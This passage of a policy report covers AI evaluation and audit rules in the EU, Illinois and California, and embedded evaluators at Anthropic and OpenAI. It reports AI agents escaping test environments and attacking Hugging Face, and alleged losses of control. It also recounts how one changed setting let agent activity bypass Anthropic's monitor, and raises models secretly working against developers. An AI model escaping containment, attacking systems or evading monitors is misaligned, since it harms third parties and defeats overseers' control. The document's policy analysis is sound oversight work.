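So far the Commission has mainly requested information, sending its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to August 29, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler,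 gives August 24. The Commission has not named the recipients, and a request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

The questions about external evaluations are probably the most useful part for evaluators. A signatory must now expect to be asked which evaluators it hired, what they could see and how long they had. Before August 2026, a company that gave poor answers risked little more than embarrassment.

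The Commission toughened its language after OpenAI's agents escaped. On September 11 its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers it was "high time" to get their advanced models under control and said the Commission could even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building its own secure test environments and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). By early December it did not appear to have announced a compulsory evaluation, a recall or a fine under these powers.

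The EU has strong legal powers, but a shortage of people able to use them could hold the AI Office back. In 2025 the code's chairs wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They cited the UK AI Security Institute as a better recruiter, noting that it had attracted staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without having any regulation to enforce.

### The scientific panel

A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Commission. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or is powerful enough to count as a systemic-risk model. An alert can lead to an Article 92 evaluation. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, and it helps develop methods for testing models.

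The panel's power to raise alerts gives some independent scientists a direct route to the regulator. Someone who found a dangerous ability in a released model could take the evidence to a panel member, who might persuade colleagues to raise an alert. But panel members, like the experts the Commission appoints to evaluate models, must be independent of AI providers. The people with the most experience of testing unreleased models often got it by working with those providers, so the rule may exclude some of the best candidates along with the compromised ones.

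### Standards that arrive late

The code is meant to be temporary. The Act provides for harmonised standards, technical rules that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, which is stronger protection than the code gives.

The European committee responsible for the standards for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, missed its original 2025 deadline. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules, most of which will now apply from December 2027, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Those standards do not cover the evaluation of general-purpose models, for which the code remains the main guide.

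Independent evaluators have a lot to gain from helping to write the standards that eventually replace the Code of Practice. If a standard accepted automated tests run by the developer, a company could follow it, be presumed compliant and stop inviting outside evaluators. If the standard instead specified 20 days of external testing with AL2 access, companies that followed it would have to keep inviting them.

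Taking part in standard-setting is expensive, however, because experts generally join through their national standards body and attend meetings for years without pay from the committee. A large developer can assign an employee to the work, but a three-person nonprofit that did so would lose much of its capacity for research. The EU subsidises organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment in standard-setting, but it does not fund one for AI safety evaluators. Universities can sometimes spare someone, though committee work does little for an academic career.

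### Gaps in incident reporting

The EU requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to report serious incidents. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious injury, damage to property or the environment, or violations of fundamental rights. In its first report, the company gives the basic facts and can leave the analysis of causes for later. It must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

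The reporting deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face days after it happened, so the five-day deadline would have started only then. A developer that monitors its agents badly may therefore report an incident late and still meet the deadline.

The Act's definition of a serious incident lists death and injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, but it doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. The code covers them for signatories. A company that hasn't signed could argue that hackers who copied a few datasets did no serious harm to property, so it has nothing to report.

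Most near misses, situations that could have become serious incidents but didn't, go unreported because signatories need to report information about them only as background to an actual incident. If most of the 80 losses of control that California alleges did no serious harm, the AI Office might never have heard of them. Yet evaluators and other developers could learn a great deal from 80 descriptions of how agents got out of a test environment.

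Even the incident reports that companies file are confidential. The AI Office can compare them and look for patterns, but an evaluator designing a new test environment can't read them. Evaluators may report incidents to the Office, but the code doesn't require them to. Signatories do have to tell outsiders about any direct reporting channels. A confidentiality clause in an evaluator's contract could make her hesitate to report, and EU whistleblower law may not cover every arrangement under which evaluators work.

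### A stronger right for researchers who study social media

European researchers have stronger legal rights when they study social media. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can obtain internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their research must concern systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health, or companies' measures against those risks.

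A national regulator decides which researchers qualify for access to a platform's data. Applicants need to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes if sharing the data would reveal trade secrets or create a security risk, but it has to propose another way to provide what the researcher needs.

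A separate part of Article 40 gives researchers, including some at nonprofits, access to data that is already public on these platforms. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. The fine makes the right more credible than a company's promise. The vetted route to internal data opened only in October 2025.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act could help with some AI research. For example, a researcher might ask X for data on how its chatbot Grok spreads false claims on the platform. The right covers only data, so it would not give her an unreleased version of Grok or one without safeguards. The AI Act gives researchers no equivalent right to test a model.

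### Should developers choose their evaluators?

Under the code, the developer chooses who tests its model. Critics worry that developers will prefer evaluators who are quick, friendly or unlikely to find much. Evaluators may also hold back for fear of not being invited again, as some told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in California.

The code requires a signatory to explain its choice of evaluator to the AI Office and describe the access it provided. The signatory must also attach any available external reports, as far as confidentiality allows, and leave the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. These safeguards should expose an obviously unqualified evaluator, but they would be less effective against a competent one who had learned not to ask certain questions.

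Developers have a reasonable case for keeping some control over who evaluates their models. An evaluator with access to an unreleased model could leak it, and few organisations have the expertise and security to do the work. A regulator might take months to assign an evaluator, or might choose a group that is expert in statistics but lacks the knowledge of viruses needed to test for biological risks.

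The Indian pollution experiment by Duflo and colleagues is the best evidence that it matters who chooses the auditor. Factories ordinarily hired and paid their own auditors. The researchers instead assigned auditors to some of the factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the changes came together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from removing the factories' choice of auditor. Measuring chimney smoke is also simpler than judging whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon.

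The EU could borrow some of this while still giving developers a say in who evaluates them. A company might choose from a list that the AI Office had approved, or pick one evaluator while the Office picked another. Under the current Act, once the Commission's test environments are ready and if it has grounds to investigate, it could use its Article 92 powers to rerun some of the tests done by a company's chosen evaluators. Evaluators who know their tests could be rerun may be less inclined to soften their reports.

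## Audit laws in California and Illinois

Under the EU's code of practice, developers should let outsiders test their most powerful models. American states began with less demanding rules that require developers to publish safety plans and report serious accidents. In 2026 two states went further. Illinois passed a law that will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California passed two laws on who may work as an AI auditor, but it still doesn't require any company to hire one.

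### Safety plans and incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess catastrophic risks, work with third parties and protect their model weights from theft. They must follow it or risk a fine. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

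Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow enough that OpenAI could argue it had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), campaigners want a lower threshold to cover attacks like this. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that the reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so outside evaluators can't learn from them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but demands more detailed frameworks and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither state requires an outside check that a company has followed its framework.

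### What Illinois will audit

Illinois added that check in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the state Senate 52 to 5. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported it.

Illinois's audit duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a company that qualifies after those duties begin has 90 days before the audit duty applies to it.

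The auditor must determine whether the developer complied with the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis of a California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists what the Illinois audit report must contain. The report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, give the reasons for it, and assess whether the developer has given senior staff the power to enforce the rules. It must also name the people who did the audit and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work.

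Illinois's attorney general and its emergency management agency can read the full audit report. The public gets a high-level summary on the developer's website, so an outside researcher may learn that the auditor found a problem without learning enough to study it.

How much the audit achieves will depend largely on the framework, which the developer writes itself. Suppose a developer's framework promises biology testers 20 business days with each new model, but the testers get four. The auditor would have to report this if she considered it material. If the framework had promised only "adequate time", she would have a much less definite standard to check against. The law requires frameworks to address certain subjects, including third-party evaluations and the risks of using models internally, but a company can address a subject without promising much.

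The audit will therefore make it riskier for companies to make big promises and then break them. Some may respond by keeping their promises and others by promising less. Nobody can yet tell which will be more common, because the first audits are more than a year away.

### Why California started with the auditors

California legislators had tried several times to require audits. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required third-party safety audits of the largest developers. An early version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but its supporters dropped the requirement to reduce opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators also removed audit requirements from bills on companion chatbots and on AI in health care. Meanwhile, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts Newsom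 had convened, concluded that the industry needed independent evaluation.

In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations complained that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent". They wrote that it had no agreed procedures and no professional rules to hold auditors to account. The committee's analysts thought the failed bills might have failed because companies would not accept compulsory audits until someone had settled who was fit to do them. Newsom signed two laws on that subject on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a voluntary higher status for expert ones.

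SB 813 lost its most ambitious parts shortly before it passed. The July version would have set up a seven-member AI Standards and Safety Commission to write two kinds of standards. Minimum compliance standards would have been used to judge whether an AI system met state law, and advanced safety standards whether it went well beyond the law and had kept its risks at an appropriate level.

The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for fields as different as health care, transport and cybersecurity. On August 24 legislators removed the commission and both kinds of standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the cuts but still opposed the bill. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) prints the final version under a summary that still describes the commission, so the text of the law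 is a more reliable guide than the summary.

With the commission gone, California will assess the auditors but has no safety standard of its own for the models they examine. Applicants for expert status propose their own benchmarks and methods. This lets evaluators adapt as the technology changes, but two recognised auditors could use different methods on the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

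### What registered auditors must do

The scope of both laws depends on the term "covered AI audit", which means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has put in place for an AI model and needs in order to comply with state law. The 2025 version of AB 1405 covered only audits that a state statute required, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*. The legislature kept removing such requirements from its bills, so the register might have listed very few people. The final wording also covers audits that companies choose to buy.

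From January 1, 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered audit in California must be registered, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must show their registration number in all their advertising, and the public can report them for misconduct. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

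Auditors must turn down work if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. They also cannot seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. The final law apparently lets an auditor start work for the company within days of finishing the audit, as long as they did not discuss the job before the audit ended.

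Legislators also narrowed the rule on former employees. The earlier version barred auditors from examining any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to Mondaq, the final rule applies only to people who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. Someone who left Anthropic's safety team in March could not audit that team's work in September, but a former Anthropic sales manager probably could. The narrower rule helps small safety organisations, which often hire from the companies they examine.

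Auditors also cannot evaluate their own earlier work. An organisation that tested a model for biological risks before release might therefore be unable to audit whether the developer had kept its promises on biological testing. Because there are so few specialist evaluators, developers may have to choose whether to use each one for testing or for auditing.

According to Mondaq, auditors must keep every report and its supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must state the audit's scope, limitations and results, and how the company should correct any deficiencies.

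### Expert status and its value in court

SB 813 lets California's Government Operations Agency designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO must have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system, which is closer to what safety evaluators do than checking compliance is. The agency must consider whether applicants have competent staff and can manage conflicts of interest. It can suspend an IVO for failings such as dishonesty, poor records or weak cybersecurity.

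An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but it can't accept terms that make the payment depend on the result. It also can't depend on the company for its operations or management. The EU's code rules out financial dependence as well, whereas California requires only that the IVO prevent its financial relationships from affecting its judgement. A nonprofit that earned most of its income from one developer might therefore qualify in California but not in Europe. Every year, an IVO must tell the agency and the legislature about any changes to its funding that bear on its independence.

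SB 813 also gives companies a reason to buy audits that the law does not require. If someone sues over harm that an AI system allegedly caused, the fact that the company had an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A judge or jury can treat the audit as evidence that the company was careful but can still decide otherwise.

An audit could also hurt the company that paid for it. If an auditor had examined OpenAI's test environments in June 2026 and found them secure, OpenAI could now use the report to defend itself against California's lawsuit. But if the auditor had warned that nobody was watching the agents properly, the state could use the report to show that OpenAI knew about the problem. A company's lawyers might therefore recommend a narrow audit, or advise against having one.

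The Business Software Alliance complains that the law does not specify who identifies these standards or how. It also worries that companies will feel obliged to buy audits defensively. It asked for a clause barring anyone from using the lack of an audit as proof of fault, but the legislature did not add one.

### When the rules start

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26*, which directs the Government Operations Agency to carry them out faster. Mondaq's summary gives two dates for the auditor register, May 1 and December 1, 2027, but the order's text supports December. Its May deadline applies to the section of SB 813 on IVOs, and its December deadline applies to section 11549.82 of the Government Code. The order doesn't describe section 11549.82, but the section must cover the register if, as the governor's office has explained, the order speeds up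 both laws.

| Task | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria for IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Stop unregistered people doing covered audits | January 1, 2029 | No change |

Auditors should therefore have about a year when registration is optional. Illinois's audit duty begins in January 2028, near the start of that period, so the first Illinois auditors may not have registered in California. They might never need to, because "state law" in a California statute normally means California's own law. But the two states' framework duties are so similar that one audit would probably check compliance with both, and the California rules would then apply.

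### Three jobs under the definitions

Suppose a developer hires the three-person nonprofit to check whether the developer followed its published framework last year. SB 53 makes that framework binding, so the nonprofit would be assessing processes the developer needs in order to comply with state law. That work would be a covered audit, and from 2029 the nonprofit would have to register before offering to do it.

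Suppose the developer asks the same three people to test whether an unreleased model could help someone make a dangerous virus. This is probably not a covered audit, because they would be examining the model's abilities rather than the company's controls. That should hold even if the developer's framework promises such a test, because the nonprofit would be carrying out the process, not auditing it.

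Tests of safeguards are harder to classify. The METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems was looking for weaknesses, not checking legal compliance. But if Anthropic's framework commits it to monitoring its agents, the employee was assessing systems that Anthropic needs in order to comply. On a literal reading, that makes the test a covered audit. AB 1405 lets the agency write regulations, and evaluators should ask it to settle this point before 2029.

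A university researcher who tests a chatbot's safeguards through her own account has a better argument for not registering. SB 813 defines an AI auditor as someone who conducts an audit "on behalf of a third party", and nobody has hired her. She might need to register if a developer or a charity paid her laboratory to do the same tests, because the definition includes academic institutions. The digest of AB 1405 uses slightly broader wording, describing a ban on any "unregistered person" conducting a covered audit, so a cautious university might want the agency to confirm that independent research is exempt.

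### What registration would cost a small nonprofit

The agency has not yet set the annual fee. The money will go towards running the register, so the fee could be high if few auditors join and the legislature doesn't contribute.

The paperwork may burden a small group more than the fee. According to Mondaq, an applicant must list the California laws it audits against, its qualifications and its services. It must also submit a standard operating procedure that refers to recognised technical standards. If this took one of the three researchers two months, the nonprofit would lose about 6% of its working time for the year. After that, it would have to report important changes within 90 days. It would also have to store a developer's confidential documents securely for ten years, longer than many small nonprofits last.

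Licensed accountants who are in good standing and meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, because the state's accountancy board already supervises them. The exemption avoids duplication, but it also gives large accounting firms an advantage over AI safety specialists who have no accountant on staff.

The nonprofit could avoid all these costs by doing only capability evaluations and independent research. It might lose that option if California adopts the recommendations that Newsom's administration published in November.

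### The November 2026 recommendations

Newsom's order also asked the agency for ideas on strengthening the state's AI laws. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated November 16. The agency wrote it with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies regulation and AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University.

The agency recommends binding safety standards for large developers and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. California would then require evaluations as well as audits,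 and an organisation like SecureBio might need a licence for work it can now do without one.

CalMatters reports that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or lacked expertise. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours. Wiblin adds in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that developers would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. This requirement would presumably cover most of the 80 incidents in California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

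The agency also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies instead of letting them hire their own. It does not recommend actually making this change, although the change has the best supporting evidence, from the experiment with Indian pollution auditors.

Another proposal would add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. Nonprofits that can't afford to run large models might benefit a great deal from the cluster. But the surcharge would make every audit more expensive, so companies might buy only the audits the law requires. A tax on AI companies' computing would raise money without discouraging audits.

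None of this is law. The legislature returns on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers. Wiblin, who supports the plan, points out that an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. Legislators could act sooner with a two-thirds majority or in a special session. Wiblin also expects companies to challenge such a law in court, perhaps by arguing that it restricts free speech or regulates conduct outside California.

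### Would limits on AI-run research stop safety research?

The agency is also worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more powerful successors without human help. It recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Wiblin describes quarterly reports that would include how much computing power goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could limit that amount if it considered the risk unacceptable.

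Safety researchers also use AI agents, for example to write test questions, search for ways around a model's safeguards or look for signs of deception in its internals. Whether a cap would restrict this work depends on how the legislature defines AI research. Wiblin warns that companies will relabel their work to escape the cap if the definition allows it. A definition broad enough to prevent relabelling would probably include automated safety research.

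Suppose the state set the cap at 10% of a developer's computing power. A developer that uses 8% for agents that improve its training methods and 4% for agents that test its safeguards would be 2 percentage points over the limit. It could comply by halving the computing power it uses for safety tests, and commercial pressure would make that tempting, but the riskier research on training methods would continue unchanged even though the cap was meant to reduce danger.

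An exemption for safety research would avoid this problem, but developers could easily abuse it because the same research can also make models more capable. For example, agents that find errors in a model's reasoning can help the developer train a better model. A narrower exemption could cover tests of finished models if the developer didn't use the results for training, and an IVO could check this. Safety research that involves training models would still come under the cap, so legislators might give it a separate allowance.

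Independent researchers would probably be less affected, because the limits would apply to developers. A university running agents on its own computers should not be covered, but a nonprofit that relied on a developer's free credits might be, since its experiments would use computing power that the developer had to report.

### Box-ticking and levels of assurance

Critics of compulsory audits fear that they will become box-ticking. Illinois's law is open to this objection because its audits check compliance rather than danger. The requirement to assess internal controls helps a little, because the auditor must check whether anyone at the company has the authority to enforce the plan. California's proposed binding standards would help more, because a company would no longer write all of its own rules.

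A January 2026 paper on frontier auditing by Brundage and colleagues warns about box-ticking and proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At level 4, they check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The highest levels need techniques that do not exist yet.

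These levels would make it harder for a company to present a quick review as a thorough one. Illinois has not adopted them, but it requires auditors to describe their methods, so a reader of the full report could estimate the level. However, a level measures only how far to trust the auditor's conclusions, so a high level would not make up for a weak framework.

### Auditors who need their clients

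Evaluators' fear of losing access came up again at a California Senate hearing in October, where Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, as CalMatters reports. The pressure is probably greater than in financial auditing, because there are so few clients that an auditor who loses one can't easily replace it.

SB 813 bars a company from paying an auditor more for a good result, but the company can still hire a different auditor next time. The threat of removal from the register should deter outright dishonesty, but it is less likely to deter an auditor from leaving out an awkward question. Having the state assign auditors, or paying them from a common pool, would address this more directly, provided the state could recruit people able to judge evaluators.

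### The software industry's complaint

Software companies argue that state audit rules will subject them to conflicting requirements. TechNet, a trade association, told the California committee that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own schemes for verifying AI. The Business Software Alliance prefers that states rely on international standards. It also called SB 813 premature because California had not yet decided which uses of AI needed outside verification.

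The Alliance said it was premature to create a system for approving auditors when audits were not compulsory. A year earlier, other business groups had opposed audits because no such system existed. Either objection is reasonable alone, but they are hard to reconcile, because a legislature that accepted both would never introduce either measure.

Fragmentation is a more reasonable concern, though more for auditors than for developers. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California, New York and Illinois laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice. Under SB 813, the agency must also follow existing standards where practicable and accept work done to comply with similar rules elsewhere. A large developer with a legal department can handle the remaining differences.

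Separate state approval processes would be harder for a small evaluator than for a large one. If Ohio and Connecticut each introduced their own, a three-person nonprofit might have to prove its competence three times, fill out three sets of forms and perhaps pay three fees. A national licence would avoid this, and two members of Congress have drafted a bill to create one.

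## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and the staff who speak to them

No American law yet requires AI developers to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Those who have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI did so under voluntary agreements that set what they could see and publish. These agreements do much less for the companies' own employees, who may know about problems but can lose their jobs for telling an outsider. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and two of them said the company had objected to how they dealt with outside evaluators.

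### Two early assessments

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's agent monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, this was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The monitor covered only activity that Anthropic's software labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. One of the flaws the employee found was that changing a single setting changed this label, so the agent's activity bypassed the monitor entirely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is why the evaluator had to work inside the company.

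The pilot showed that an outsider could find weaknesses the company had missed. The evaluator tested only part of the company's monitoring, so it remained unclear whether the rest worked. METR and Anthropic had only tentative plans for a follow-up, and developers change their internal systems so often that a finding of no weaknesses would soon be out of date.

OpenAI hosted the second assessment in July and August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research wanted to find out what the agents had done and why. METR supplied two employees and a contractor and took no payment from OpenAI (CNBC, 2026). They planned to spend two days on site, but early versions of their report had gaps, so OpenAI agreed to two more visits, bringing the total to six days.

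The evaluators could not send prompts to the model involved, so they could not check how it behaved under slightly different conditions. They also could not look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They worked from records that OpenAI had selected, asked how the company had compiled them, and requested a fuller set of transcripts, but they might never have known if the records had left out a group of agents. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

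The public still learned far more about the scale of the attack from their report than it had from OpenAI. They called the investigation "brief", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and many people in the field wanted evaluators to have better access next time.

### What the companies promised and what they signed

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

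At the end of September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. NPR reported that they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could satisfy that wording with much less than Amodei and Altman had offered.

Anthropic signed first with Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, supplies the evaluators. Anthropic pays for their work directly. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR staff employee-like access to its offices, hardware and internal tools. According to the Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including "model architectures", which it considered especially likely to leak.

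The exception for architectures, meaning models' internal designs, could matter a great deal because some architectures would let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Developers rely on that written reasoning to notice when an agent is misbehaving, so METR might confirm that a monitor works today without learning that the next architecture will make it useless.

OpenAI said in October that it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood staff assessed its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. Apollo Research will examine whether models might secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement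 learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

On paper, the new evaluators get more access than the July team did. ITPro quotes OpenAI as offering model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs.

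Access to people is more limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in an NPR story that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

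Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of partners but argued that the programme did not fulfil Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI had presented the programme as meeting the White House accord and had not mentioned the pledge. The criticism seems fair, because an Apollo evaluator, unlike an employee, can't ask someone at lunch which test results worry her without telling the company.

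### The terms that make an assessment independent

Charnock and colleagues say an evaluator should have the same access as a developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and should be able to ask for more as she learns what to look for. If the developer refuses a request, it should have to give a specific reason. An honest company could easily do this, and it would let an evaluator report that she had asked for the monitoring logs, for example, and how the company had responded.

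Security is the usual reason for refusing. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to identify what could go wrong. Their report for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, had Google's support. They list seven categories of risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
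- tampering with the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

They match these risks to six kinds of access, from sending prompts to using the developer's computing infrastructure, and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for each precaution. This makes it harder for a developer to cite "security" as a general objection. For example, an evaluator who needs to read incident reports is unlikely to steal a model, so a rule against copying the reports may be enough.

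Working on site can reduce some of these risks. A remote evaluator may need login details that a hacker could steal, whereas an embedded one can use a company laptop in a locked room. But she may overhear unrelated secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from irrelevant operations, logging what they do and limiting what they can take out of the building. If the company kept the only copy of her notes, however, she might be unable to defend a finding it later disputed.

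The AI Evaluator Forum has set out minimum conditions for credible embedded work. Evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, have no significant commercial ties to the developer, and accept no payment that depends on the result. Accenture's separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools would be hard to reconcile with the condition on commercial ties.

An evaluator has little editorial control if the developer can redact whatever it likes. Charnock and colleagues would let developers remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would state whether any redaction affected her conclusions. If she found that a monitor missed 40% of simulated attacks, the company could reasonably delete instructions for evading the monitor, but not the miss rate.

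The same paper mentions exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication. These might persuade a nervous company to take part but would largely defeat the purpose, since the company could withdraw after reading an embarrassing draft. Developers might also invite evaluators only when they expected good results. Partly for this reason, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

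Evaluators on long assignments may grow friendly with the people they assess or hope to work for them. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. OpenAI's protocol also includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. A strict ban on past connections would be impractical in AI because many of the people qualified to assess a developer have worked for one.

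An evaluator also needs to know what to do if she finds something urgent and nobody acts on it. Charnock and colleagues propose that she go first to a named senior employee, then to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and finally to the government. If her contract doesn't cover this, she may have to choose between waiting for the next public report and breaking her confidentiality agreement.

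### Lawsuits and lost access

Developers worry about what evaluators might have to tell a court. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give a security consultant's report on a data breach to customers who were suing the bank. Capital One argued that the report was protected because its lawyers had commissioned it for the litigation. The court rejected this because the bank would have wanted a similar report even without the litigation. A developer that hosts evaluators for ordinary safety reasons would have a weaker argument for secrecy.

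Even with a confidentiality agreement, METR could not ignore a valid subpoena in, for example, California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The agreement can require the evaluator to warn the developer about a subpoena, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep trade secrets out of the public record. Charnock and colleagues admit that voluntary assessments could expose well-intentioned developers to legal trouble while those that refuse evaluators avoid it. Because an assessment that could never reveal wrongdoing would reassure nobody, they conclude that developers will largely have to accept this risk.

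Evaluators need legal protection too. The contract should include a safe harbour so that they don't abandon useful tests within the agreed scope for fear of legal action by the company.

Losing access is harder to guard against. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. A developer can sue an evaluator who leaks a secret, but the evaluator has no comparable remedy if the developer quietly declines to renew a contract after a critical report.

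Nuclear regulation avoids this imbalance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and the plant's owner can't remove them for writing a critical report. A contract between an AI developer and an evaluator could forbid the developer to end an assessment because of its findings. The evaluator would then have to prove that the findings were the reason, as employees must in most disputes over dismissal.

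### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

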